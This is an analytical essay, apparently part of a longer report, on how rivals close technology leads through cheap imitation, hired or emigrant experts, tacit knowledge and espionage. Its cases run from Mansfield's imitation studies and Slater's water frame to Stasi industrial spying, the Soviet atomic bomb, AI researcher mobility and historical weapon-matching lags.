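However, cheap copying does seem to make it harder for one firm to dominate. In the 1981 study, rivals were more likely to enter the market within four years when imitation cost little compared with the original innovation. Mansfield also reported that in industries whose products are cheap to copy, the largest firms tend to have a smaller share of the market. He called the relationship surprisingly close but noted that the data were limited.

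Few rivals were able to copy a given innovation. The median American industry had three to five firms able to copy a major innovation and six to ten able to copy a typical one. In the Swiss survey, the median was three for a major innovation, five for a typical process and six for a typical product. The fastest of these firms probably needed less time than the typical figures.

### Why Japanese firms saved more than American ones

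The saving from copying also depends on who does it. In Mansfield's 1988 study, both American and Japanese firms reported that the Japanese developed new products and processes faster and more cheaply. The American firms estimated that development took 6% longer in American firms than in Japanese ones, and the Japanese firms estimated 18%.

Mansfield compared 30 pairs of American and Japanese firms, matched by industry and size. He asked how much time and money they had spent on the products they introduced from 1975 to 1985. The Japanese firms took about 25% less time and spent about 50% less money on products based mainly on outside technology than on products based on their own. The American firms saved almost no time or money by using outside technology. When both used their own technology, the two countries' firms did not differ significantly in time or money spent.

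The American result is compatible with the 1981 study, in which American firms saved a third by copying. That study compared the copier with the innovator on the same product, while this one compared a firm's products that used outside technology with its own inventions. If a firm chooses more ambitious products to copy, it can spend two thirds of what the inventor spent and still spend as much as it does on its own average product. Also, some of the products that used outside technology were not copies.

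The American firms saved time and money during development but lost those savings when they brought the product to market. At that stage, products based on outside technology cost them about as much as their own inventions and took longer. The Japanese firms spent less than half as much bringing products based on outside technology to market as they spent on their own inventions. Mansfield attributed part of the difference to strategy: the Japanese more often redesigned the product and made it much cheaper to manufacture, while the Americans spent heavily on marketing. The imitation cost ratio therefore depends on the follower's skills and choices as well as the technology, so a single average like 65% can be badly wrong for a particular rival.

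Japan overtook the United States in industrial robots, a technology the United States had done most to invent. Japan began to acquire American robot technology in the 1960s. In the United States, it took about 12 years from the first use of robots in an industry for half of the major potential users to begin using them, compared with about eight years in Japan. Mansfield found that Japan's later start could explain the whole difference, because Japanese firms could learn from earlier experience in the United States and elsewhere.

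By 1985, the Japanese firms in Mansfield's sample used four to eight times as many robots per employee as the American ones, depending on the industry. Much of that gap arose because Japanese firms accepted lower returns on investment. They often bought robots that promised a return of 20%, while American firms frequently insisted on 30% or more. Mansfield estimated that if the Japanese firms had demanded the same returns as the American ones, they would have used at most half as many robots.

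## What have emigrants and hired experts carried abroad?

A follower that lacks the skill to copy a technology can hire people who have it. Britain, the leader in the Industrial Revolution, spent more than a century trying to prevent this. In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice skilled workers abroad, and in 1750 it raised the penalty to £500 and a year in prison for each worker enticed. Workers who ignored an official warning to come home could lose their property and their rights as British subjects. In 1750 Parliament also banned the export of tools for making wool and silk, and in 1774 it banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen. In the 1780s it extended the bans to plans and models of textile machines and to much of the iron industry's equipment.

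Britain's bans on the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery were hard to enforce. A customs officer could not easily tell a mechanic from a farm worker, and smugglers took machines apart and shipped the pieces under false labels. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824. It ended the machinery ban in 1843, after the government had spent nearly two decades licensing exceptions.

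### Slater and Cockerill

Samuel Slater was the most famous worker to leave illegally. At 14 he became an apprentice in Derbyshire to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright. In 1769 Arkwright had patented the water frame, a water-powered machine that spun many strong cotton threads at once. Slater spent more than six years learning how to build and run the machines and manage a mill. In 1789, aged 21, he sailed for New York. He had memorised the designs and carried no drawings or models.

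Moses Brown, a merchant in Providence, Rhode Island, owned spinning frames that American mechanics had copied from British designs, but nobody could get them to work properly. Slater reached nearby Pawtucket in January 1790, judged the frames useless and began building new ones with a local carpenter and an ironmaker. His carding machine, which combs raw cotton straight, at first rolled the cotton into clumps because its wire teeth were bent at the wrong angle. By 20 December he had corrected the angle and was spinning cotton by water power.

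The water frame took 21 years to reach the United States, but only 11 months once someone who understood it had arrived in Pawtucket. War with Britain, which took up eight of the other 20 years, also contributed to the delay. Even so, 21 years was very fast compared with the average lag for mechanised spindles, which was more than a century.

David Jeremy's *Transatlantic Industrial Revolution* (1981) credits emigrant artisans with the largest role in bringing textile machinery to America. Lags varied by machine. America trailed practical British use of the power loom by at most about a decade. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in 1785, 29 years before Francis Cabot Lowell had one working in Massachusetts, but Cartwright's loom worked badly, and British manufacturers were only starting to use better ones in large numbers when Lowell toured their mills in 1810–12. The self-acting mule,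 an automatic spinning machine that Richard Roberts perfected in 1830, also took about ten years to arrive, after American buyers smuggled one through France in pieces.

An emigrant knows the technology only as it was when he left. Slater's younger brother John gathered newer technical information in Manchester and Oldham before joining him in 1803, which helped keep the family's mills up to date.

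William Cockerill, a mechanic from Lancashire, played roughly the same role in Belgium as Slater did in the United States. In 1799 he built wool-carding and wool-spinning machines for manufacturers in Verviers, and in 1807 he opened a large machine works in Liège that sold to customers across Europe. His son John founded an ironworks and engineering factory at nearby Seraing in 1817, and boasted that he had new inventions there ten days after they came out in England. William had earlier tried to establish himself in Russia and Sweden, with little success. He had much the same skills in all three countries, but Verviers had an established wool industry whose owners wanted his machines.

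### How much did skilled migrants add?

Slater and Cockerill are famous because they succeeded, so their careers do not show what skilled migrants usually contribute. Two studies of people fleeing persecution give better evidence, because these migrants did not leave home to find the best market for their skills.

After Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, about 200,000 Huguenots (French Protestants) fled. Between 16,000 and 20,000 went to Brandenburg-Prussia, a much less developed country. They brought a secret way of dyeing cloth, a way of printing on cotton and a machine for knitting stockings. Hornung (2014), in *Immigration and the Diffusion of Technology*, matched immigration lists from 1700 with a Prussian survey of 750 textile manufactories in 1802. He compared manufactories in towns with many Huguenots to those in towns with few or none, allowing for differences in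 the manufactories' workers, looms and materials.

For every additional percentage point of Huguenots in a town's population in 1700, its textile manufactories produced about 1.5% more from the same inputs a century later. Huguenots averaged 5.8% of the population in the towns that took them in, which implies an output advantage of about 9%.

Prussian officials might have sent the refugees to towns that were going to prosper anyway. To check, Hornung used only the differences in settlement predicted by each town's population losses in the Thirty Years' War. Officials wanted to fill empty houses, and plague had emptied many in rich and poor towns alike. The result was almost the same, but it adds little certainty because the losses predicted settlement only weakly. His comparison with other industries is more convincing. Most of the Huguenot craftsmen had worked in textiles. A generally favourable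 location should have helped other industries too, but he found no significant effect across 694 manufactories outside textiles.

Manufactories further from the nearest Huguenot colony were also less productive in 1802. After a hundred years, the know-how had still not spread evenly within one country, although part of the lasting advantage may have come from textile firms clustering together.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) identified 535 academic chemists in Germany and Austria. The Nazis dismissed 93 of them from universities, mostly because they were Jewish, and 26 of those 93 later worked in the United States. The study compared the 60 US Patent Office technology classes in which these émigrés held patents with another 106 in which other German and Austrian chemists held patents but the émigrés did not.

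After 1933, American inventors' patents rose from 149 to 287 a year in the average émigré class and from 218 to 249 in the average comparison class. These counts exclude the émigrés' own patents. After adjusting for other differences, such as the age of each technology, Moser and her coauthors attributed about 75 extra patents per class per year to the émigrés, or 31% of the average in the comparison classes.

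The émigrés might have moved into fields that were about to grow in America. A second estimate therefore used the fields in which dismissed chemists had held patents before 1933, when they could not have been choosing with an American career in mind. It gave a larger increase, of 71%. Moser and colleagues think this is partly because antisemitism had kept the émigrés out of some of the most promising fields. When they allowed each class to continue its own earlier trend, many of the effects for individual years were no longer statistically significant, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Younger German chemists also emigrated and worked in the same fields, so the 26 professors probably caused only part of the increase.

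The increase came from newcomers, as American chemists who already held patents did not become more productive. An extra 58 inventors a year entered the average émigré class, and about three quarters of them had never held a patent in any of the 166 classes. The effect was greatest in the 1950s and early 1960s. The émigré chemists' largest contribution took two decades because it depended on drawing other people into their fields, whereas Slater had a machine running within a year because he was reproducing one he knew.

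### Why people carry what papers do not

Brown's useless spinning frames suggest that a description or copy of a machine can leave out something essential. The sociologist Harry Collins saw this happen in modern laboratories when he followed attempts to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser (Collins 1974, *The TEA Set*). A Canadian defence laboratory had first operated one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. Someone who had already built the simplest version could make another in a few days, mostly from ordinary laboratory equipment.

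Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, though several had tried. Every successful laboratory had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or had taken on someone from it. Four of the 12 main transfers of information he traced involved a person moving for a long period. Another British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work and gave up.

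Part of the reason was that scientists deliberately withheld details. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article always contained enough to prove the achievement but never enough for anyone else to repeat it. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, knowing that visitors would not think to ask about the most important details.

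The builders also did not fully understand their own lasers. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of a large, heavy capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. Anyone working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench, but the wire to the upper electrode was then too long, and its electrical inductance stopped the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode because they had seen it done there, and they could do this without knowing that the short wire was crucial.

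Experts can also pass on unnecessary difficulties. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be extremely precise. A British group found such precise electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both were completely successful. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other, but they saw each other as competitors.

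Such a delay can last much longer than six months. Russian scientists measured the quality factor of sapphire, which describes how slowly its vibrations die away, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result in 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least some of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

If essential know-how exists only in people, a country can also lose it. Mackenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that the world could uninvent nuclear weapons in this sense. Physics textbooks would survive disarmament, but the last experienced designers would eventually die, and their successors would have to go through something like the original process of invention. Computer programs of up to a million lines already contained much of the American weapons laboratories' knowledge, but the designers Mackenzie and Spinardi interviewed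 insisted that these programs did not replace human judgement.

An American experiment in the 1960s suggests that weapon design, at least, would be easier to recover. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory recruited three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and gave them access only to unclassified information. By 1967 they had produced a design the laboratory considered credible, but they did not have to build it or produce the plutonium. Mackenzie and Spinardi themselves accepted that a country willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device fairly quickly. Losing the experts would therefore slow rearmament but not reliably prevent it.

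### When an expert is not enough

Britain's atomic bomb shows that experienced people can do little without an industry behind them. Several British scientists had worked on the bomb that the Americans tested in 1945, and Britain set out to copy it. Mackenzie and Spinardi report that copying it took longer than the Manhattan Project had, and that the result differed significantly from the original. Dennis lists what else a weapons programme requires, hardly any of which a few returning physicists could supply: nuclear material, processing plants, computing power, specialists in materials and electronics, money, test sites, and institutions able to manage a very large construction project.

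Prussia's rulers paid Huguenots to set up large manufactories, many of which made luxury goods that few Prussians wanted or could afford. Most of these businesses failed, often soon after the subsidies ended. In a 1769 list of Prussian manufactories, only one of the 402 textile firms with a known founding date dated from before 1700, and the average founding year was 1754.

Hornung thinks the failed manufactories still did some good because they trained local people. Many of the contracts required the owner to teach Prussian apprentices. When a manufactory closed, craftsmen bought or leased its equipment and set up smaller businesses, which did much better. But Prussia took decades to benefit, and such a delay would be little use to a country trying to match a rival's weapon within a few years.

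A host government can also waste the experts it has. The Soviet Union took German rocket engineers east after the war but largely kept them apart from its main programme. Slater, by contrast, had financing from Brown's partners, skilled local craftsmen to make his parts, and customers who wanted cotton yarn.

### Qian Xuesen's return to China

Qian Xuesen is the most famous modern example of an expert whom a leading country handed to a rival. He moved from China to the United States to study in 1935, became a prominent rocket scientist and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. In 1950 the American government accused him of being a communist and withdrew his security clearance. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him and then restricted his movements until 1955, when they let him go during negotiations over Americans held by China. Dan Kimball, a senior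 navy official who had wanted to keep him in the country, later called this the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

China put Qian in charge of its new missile research institute in 1956 and launched its first ballistic missile in November 1960. That missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and the Soviet Union had supplied examples, drawings and engineers before withdrawing its advisers in 1960, so the quick launch is weak evidence of Qian's own contribution. The first missile that Chinese engineers designed themselves, the Dongfeng-2, crashed on its first flight in 1962, and an improved version succeeded in 1964.

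Qian had been shut out of secret American work since 1950, so his knowledge of the latest American rockets was five years old when he arrived in China. He was probably more valuable for his ability to plan a missile programme, choose its research problems and train its engineers. Nobody can say how much longer China would have taken to develop missiles without him, because Soviet help arrived at almost the same time.

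### AI researchers on the move

AI researchers move between companies far more easily than Qian could move between countries. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and it released its first Claude model in March 2023, on the same day OpenAI released GPT-4. In the summer of 2025 Meta, whose models had disappointed, hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some more than $100 million. One recruit, Shengjia Zhao, had helped create ChatGPT and became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory.

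People do not always move from leaders to followers. The investment firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI and helped found the rival Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI. A company that attracts its competitors' best people can extend a lead by hiring, as well as close one.

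California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In Britain, Google DeepMind has reportedly required some departing staff to wait as long as a year, on full pay, before working for a rival. A year's wait would hardly have reduced the value of what Slater knew about the water frame, but much of an AI researcher's knowledge of a particular model could be out of date by then. General skill in training models would last longer.

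The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that of 100 top Chinese AI researchers who were working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions. Even a few departures for China could matter a great deal, however. Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025.

China also depends less on returning experts than it did in Qian's time. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of about 200 researchers behind papers from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, and they may have brought back important know-how.

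China has also begun to worry about losing know-how. According to news reports in 2025, the authorities advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to travel to the United States, and DeepSeek held some employees' passports. A government can identify leading AI researchers more easily than British customs officers could pick out mechanics in a crowd of emigrants, because the researchers put their names on their papers.

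## How much does espionage close a gap?

A follower that cannot hire the experts it wants can try to steal what they know. Researchers can rarely measure how much this helps, because intelligence services keep their records secret. East Germany is an exception because the electronic files of its foreign intelligence service survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used these files in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* to estimate that, without industrial espionage, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War.

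### East Germany's informants in the West

After the Second World War the United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, and East Germany increasingly stole what it could not buy. The Stasi, the Ministry for State Security, was responsible for the thefts, and most of its informants were ordinary engineers and scientists in Western companies. East German firms sent the Stasi lists of what they wanted. In November 1986, for example, the head of Carl Zeiss Jena, which made optical instruments and electronics, asked for samples of the one-megabit memory chip and documents about it. Informants delivered a sample and manufacturing information in 1988. By then Japanese companies had been mass-producing such chips for about two years.

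Glitz and Meyersson (2017) explained their method in an earlier draft with the same title, though some of its estimates differ from the published ones. The Stasi's database listed 189,725 items of scientific and technical information from nearly 3,000 informants. For each item, Stasi staff recorded when it arrived, who sent it and a few keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM". Glitz and Meyersson took the 2,000 most common keywords and matched as many as they could to 16 industrial sectors. About 100,000 items concerned computers and electronics, three times as many as any other sector.

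They then calculated each sector's total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the number of workers and the amount of capital do not explain. The gap is the logarithm of West German productivity divided by East German productivity. In simplified form, their equation is:

change in gap over the next three years = a·(items stolen in the past three years ÷ output) + b·(difference in patenting) − c·(current gap) + sector effect + year effect

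The sector effect accounts for industries in which East Germany was steadily gaining or losing ground anyway, and the year effect accounts for events that affected every industry at once. In the draft, a was −0.049, so one extra stolen item per million euros of a sector's output cut the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 5% over the following three years.

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, which could make this estimate wrong in either direction. Espionage would look less useful than it was if the Stasi sent spies mainly to industries that were about to fall behind, and more useful if it favoured industries that were about to catch up anyway. Rapid progress in a West German industry would also widen the gap while giving informants more to steal.

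Glitz and Meyersson dealt with this in two ways. The Stasi could not easily move an informant from a chemical company to a computer company, so it changed its priorities mainly by recruiting new informants. The first method therefore used only the information expected from informants already active in 1970, assuming they kept reporting on the same industries. The second used the loss of productive informants, who probably stopped reporting because they retired, lost their jobs or risked being caught, and seldom because East German planners had lost interest in the industry.

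The estimated effect was about a third larger with the first method and two and a half times as large with the second. Neither difference was statistically significant, but both suggest that the simple estimate does not overstate the effect. The second method could overstate it if West Germany hunted spies hardest in its fastest-growing industries, though Glitz and Meyersson found no sign that it did. They also found that in 18 other developed countries, which received none of the stolen information, the industries the Stasi had targeted did not catch up with West Germany's.

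### A few items did most of the work

From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many of the items they received. Only 2.8% of the graded items got the top grade, "very valuable", but each of these narrowed the gap more than 70 times as much as the average item. Items graded "valuable" or "average", which made up nine tenths of the total, had no detectable effect. The grades were not entirely reliable, because items of low value also appeared to help. The published version still concludes that a small number of high-quality items produced most of the gain.

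Espionage also helped most in industries where East Germany was already close to the West German level. In the draft, an extra item had 12 times as much effect in the closest quarter of cases as in the furthest quarter, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Cohen and Levinthal's idea of absorptive capacity would predict this pattern. An average across industries or countries will therefore understate how much espionage helps a leader's closest rival.

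Espionage closed only a small part of East Germany's overall productivity gap with West Germany. By the draft's figures, East German industrial productivity was 32% of West Germany's in 1972 and 35% in 1989. Without espionage, the 1989 level would have been 13.3% lower, or about 30%. Two decades of spying therefore let East Germany catch up slightly instead of falling slightly further behind. Beintema and van Ark's *Comparative Productivity in East and West German Manufacturing Before Reunification* uses a different measure, output per hour in manufacturing, and puts East Germany at 28.6% of the West German level in 1987.

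East Germany lost ground in computers and electronics despite the thefts. Its productivity in that sector fell from 21% of the West German level in 1972 to 19% in 1989. The draft estimates that it would have fallen to 15% without espionage.

But the spying was very cheap. The last head of the foreign intelligence service put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at about 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. In their draft, Glitz and Meyersson estimated the benefit to industry in 1988 at about 7.3 billion West German marks. The benefit would have exceeded the cost even if the true cost was many times higher.

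### What the Soviet Union learned about the bomb

The Soviet atomic project could make better use of stolen secrets than most of East German industry could, because Soviet physicists were close to the frontier of their field before the war. In 1941 Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a uranium bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. British scientists had reached a similar answer only a year earlier.

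*Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) lists the main spies and what they passed on. Another spy, Oscar Seborer, became publicly known only in 2019 (*Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*, The Moscow Times, 2019).

| Spy | Position | What he passed on |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of a 1941 British report that a uranium bomb was feasible |
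| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the British team at Los Alamos | Detailed description of the plutonium bomb |
| Theodore Hall | American physicist at Los Alamos | Description of the same bomb, and ways to purify plutonium |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the shaped explosives and of the initiator, which starts the chain reaction |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge, where the Americans enriched uranium | Details of the initiator |
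| Oscar Seborer | Engineer at Los Alamos | Information on the bomb's design |

The most useful information Soviet spies gathered on the atomic bomb was probably which route to take. In March 1943 Soviet scientists learned from intelligence that a reactor running on ordinary uranium could make plutonium, and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. This route avoided uranium enrichment, which accounted for about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

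Fuchs later warned Soviet designers of a problem with plutonium that they could not have discovered themselves, because the Soviet Union had no plutonium to test at the time. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons, which would set off the chain reaction too early in a simple bomb that fires one piece of material into another. Without the warning, the designers might have spent years on a bomb that could not work.

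### What the Soviet Union still had to build

David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb project, described the work that remained in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get enough uranium, but the following year it found large deposits in its occupation zone in Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them mining or looking for uranium. Only about 100,000 worked in the weapons laboratory and the plants that made plutonium and enriched uranium.

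The Soviet Union also had to learn to make very pure graphite and uranium metal in quantity for its reactors. According to Wikipedia's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, an experimental reactor started up in late 1946 and the first plutonium production reactor in mid-1948. Operators had to shut down the production reactor when it had problems, and workers did not separate the first plutonium metal until mid-1949. Uranium enrichment went even worse and produced no bomb-grade material until 1951.

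Khariton, who led the design work, told Holloway that he and the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, copied the American plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. They could also have been imprisoned or killed if the test had failed. Soviet designers were capable of building a better bomb. One tested in 1951 weighed half as much as the first and was twice as powerful, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history website.

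### How much time did the spies save?

Ord gives one to two years as the usual estimate of the time espionage saved the Soviet atomic bomb project. The historian Richard Rhodes favours two, mainly because Soviet scientists would otherwise have learned of the plutonium route only in August 1945, when the Americans made it public. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) also cited estimates of about two years. The Carnegie Corporation of New York (2026) reports Holloway's less definite view that the secrets saved "months or even years".

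If the usual estimate is right, without spies the Soviet Union would have needed five or six years instead of four. Espionage would then have shortened the American lead by a fifth to a third.

Rhodes's reasoning may overstate the time saved. Soviet scientists knew about plutonium 29 months earlier than they otherwise would have, but could do little with the knowledge during the war. Holloway estimates that the whole project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima showed that the bomb worked. The first test came within a few months of the first plutonium metal, which suggests that plutonium production set the date. In that case, the stolen bomb design saved time only if Soviet designers would have needed more than four years to produce their own. Information that helped them build reactors sooner would have mattered more.

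Uranium from Germany may have saved almost as much time as the spies did. In 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town. Kurchatov estimated that the uranium brought the first Soviet reactor forward by a year.

American forecasts offer another rough check, since the forecasters did not know how much the spies had passed on. The CIA's history of its early estimates quotes one from October 1946 that gave a range of 1950 to 1953 for the first Soviet bomb. Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* describes a scientists' forecast of about 1951. If the Soviet Union would have taken that long without spies, espionage saved it between a few months and four years. But the forecasters had little evidence, and Arthur Compton, who had helped run the American project, said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviet Union had no bomb before 1970.

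Russian veterans of the project also disagreed about who deserved the credit. After the Soviet collapse, some former intelligence officers said they had done more than the physicists to produce the bomb. Khariton and Smirnov (1993) rejected this in *The Khariton version*. Both sides had reputations to defend. The Soviet Union's existing strength in physics supports Khariton's case, though his own decision to copy the American design supports the officers'.

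### Why stolen secrets help less than they seem to

A government has to decide whether to believe what its spies send. The British report that Cairncross supplied reached Moscow in 1941, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. The German army was also advancing on Moscow, and the Soviet government did not act on the report for about a year. Later, Kurchatov could not tell most of his scientists where his information came from, so they had to work out many results again. The repeated work took time, but it also exposed errors and taught the scientists how the bomb worked.

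Open publications helped with the checking. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared two editions of the American government's Smyth Report and noticed that the second omitted a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of fission products that can stop a reactor. They inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

Spies who steal unfinished research also steal its mistakes. In 1948 Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of an early American idea for a hydrogen bomb. The Americans had discovered by 1951 that it would not work, but Holloway (1996), in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, reports that Soviet scientists worked on it without success until early 1954. The intelligence went to a Soviet group led by Zeldovich. Andrei Sakharov, who belonged to a group led by Igor Tamm that did not receive it, came up with the design for the first Soviet hydrogen bomb, tested in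 1953. Fuchs had also passed on a second idea, radiation implosion, which later proved essential. Soviet scientists did not see its significance at the time, and neither did the Americans until 1951.

Discovering a theft can also push the leader to work harder. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), Fuchs's confession in January 1950 influenced President Truman's second directive on the hydrogen bomb.

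Relying on theft can weaken a follower's own research. In East Germany, industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. One extra piece of information per million euros of output reduced patent applications by about a third of their average level. Glitz and Meyersson's simulation suggests this cancelled roughly a quarter of the benefit of espionage. A follower with weaker research depends more on the next theft, and the stolen information may arrive only when the leader is already selling the product, as with the megabit chip.

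The historian Kristie Macrakis concluded from the Stasi's files that its technical espionage was ultimately a failure, because the secrecy that suited spying was bad for science. Glitz and Meyersson called it a success, since productivity rose even after allowing for the research that espionage displaced. The two judgements are compatible if success means a good return on a small budget and failure means that East Germany never came close to catching up.

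Most of these limits matter less to a capable rival with a specific problem to solve. The Soviet project, for example, had excellent physicists, almost unlimited resources and several spies whose reports it could compare. Ord estimates that key ideas from the British and American projects leaked within about two months to two years, and he expects spying to remain very effective. Manufacturing costs would also matter less for stolen AI model weights, since running a copy requires only suitable chips.

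### Recent thefts of industrial and chip secrets

The best evidence on recent theft measures the harm to victims. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms between 1995 and 2024. China benefited in 80% of them. Within five years of a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending were both about 40% lower than they would otherwise have been.

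Firms whose secrets did not get out suffered no such loss. At Valspar, an American paint company, a technical director downloaded trade secrets before leaving for a job in Shanghai, but police arrested him before he could deliver them. Comparing successful thefts with failed ones makes it less likely that the losses occurred because spies chose companies already heading for trouble. The sample still leaves out thefts that nobody discovered or made public.

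A fall in the victim's research spending can narrow a gap by slowing the leader, even if the thief learns little. It is harder to show that the thieves gained. American exports in the affected industries fell by 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China's share of world exports rose as a result. They warn that this finding is less certain, because Chinese exports grew even in industries where the spying had failed. Export figures also exclude any gains Chinese firms made in their home market, and do not measure whether their technology improved.

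In 2011 the Chinese wind-turbine maker Sinovel stole control software from its American supplier, AMSC, and stopped buying from it. The theft badly hurt AMSC but did not give Sinovel a lasting lead. American prosecutors said AMSC lost more than $1 billion in market value and almost 700 jobs, over half its workforce. An American jury convicted Sinovel in 2018. By then Sinovel, once China's largest turbine maker, had fallen far behind its domestic competitors, and the Shanghai stock exchange delisted it in 2020.

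In memory chips, access to equipment has mattered as much as access to secrets. In 2018 American prosecutors charged the Taiwanese chipmaker UMC and its state-backed Chinese partner, Fujian Jinhua, with stealing designs and manufacturing methods from Micron. UMC pleaded guilty to a lesser trade-secret charge in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine, but a judge acquitted Jinhua in 2024. By then the case had little effect on Jinhua's prospects, because the American government had restricted exports to it in 2018, its foreign equipment suppliers had withdrawn their engineers, and its plans for mass production had stalled.

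ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), another state-backed Chinese chipmaker, has done much better. In December 2025 South Korean prosecutors charged ten people, including former Samsung employees, over the transfer of Samsung's memory-chip technology to CXMT. They alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left Samsung. CXMT had also hired experienced Korean engineers and bought foreign equipment, so it is unclear how much the notes contributed to its progress. Prosecutors say it began mass-producing the type of memory chip involved in 2023, seven years after Samsung.

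## How quickly have rivals matched new weapons?

The strongest rival has usually matched a major weapon in less than seven years, the time CXMT took to follow Samsung. The table shows how long the second holder took to follow the first in eight cases. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) can hit targets more than 5,000 km away. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several warheads aimed at different targets.

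| Technology | What counts as having it | First | Second | Lag | Some later holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchlock guns in Japan | Making them locally | Portuguese traders bring them, 1543 | Japanese smiths, about 1544 | About 1 year | Warlords across Japan by the 1570s |
| Dreadnought battleship | A ship in service | Britain, December 1906 | Germany, October 1909 | 34 months | United States and Brazil, 1910 |
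| Fission bomb | A test | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months | Britain 1952, France 1960, China 1964 |
| Hydrogen bomb | A test of a two-stage bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, November 1955 | 36 months | Britain 1957, China 1967, France 1968 |
| Satellite | A successful launch | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months | France 1965, Japan and China 1970 |
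| ICBM | Missiles ready for use | United States, September 1959 | Soviet Union, January 1960 | 4 months | China, about 1981 |
| MIRVs | Missiles ready for use | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years | France 1985, Britain 1994 |
| Armed drone | A guided missile fired in combat | United States, October 2001 | Israel, 2004 (reported) | About 3 years | Britain 2008, Pakistan 2015 |

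The length of a lag, and even which country led, can depend on what counts as having a weapon. The Soviet Union flew an ICBM in August 1957, 15 months before the United States flew one over its full range, but the United States had missiles ready for use four months before the Soviet Union did. In August 1953, only nine months after the first American hydrogen bomb test, the Soviet Union tested a bomb that used some fusion but got most of its power from fission. It took more than two more years to test a two-stage bomb, in which a fission explosion sets off a much larger fusion one.

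European soldiers had used handguns for well over a century when Portuguese traders landed on the Japanese island of Tanegashima in 1543. The local lord bought two guns and told a swordsmith to copy them. According to a Japanese chronicle of 1606, the smith could make the barrel but not the screw that closed its rear end, until a Portuguese smith showed him how the following year. As with Slater's water frame, distance and lack of contact accounted for most of Japan's delay, and copying took about a year.

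Combat use is a poor measure of when rivals matched American armed drones. Russia first released footage of its own drone strikes, carried out in Syria, in 2021, almost 20 years after the first American drone strike. China was selling armed drones by the mid-2010s but had not used them in a war, so judging by combat use would wrongly imply that it had none. Israel was the second country to use armed drones in combat, three years after the United States, but it is an American ally, so that lag does not show how long the United States was ahead of its rivals.

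### Bostrom's table of technology races

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compiled a similar table of six races between the United States and the Soviet Union. He put the gaps at 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the hydrogen bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for ICBMs and 60 for MIRVs. He concluded that strategically important projects typically have lags of a few months to a few years.

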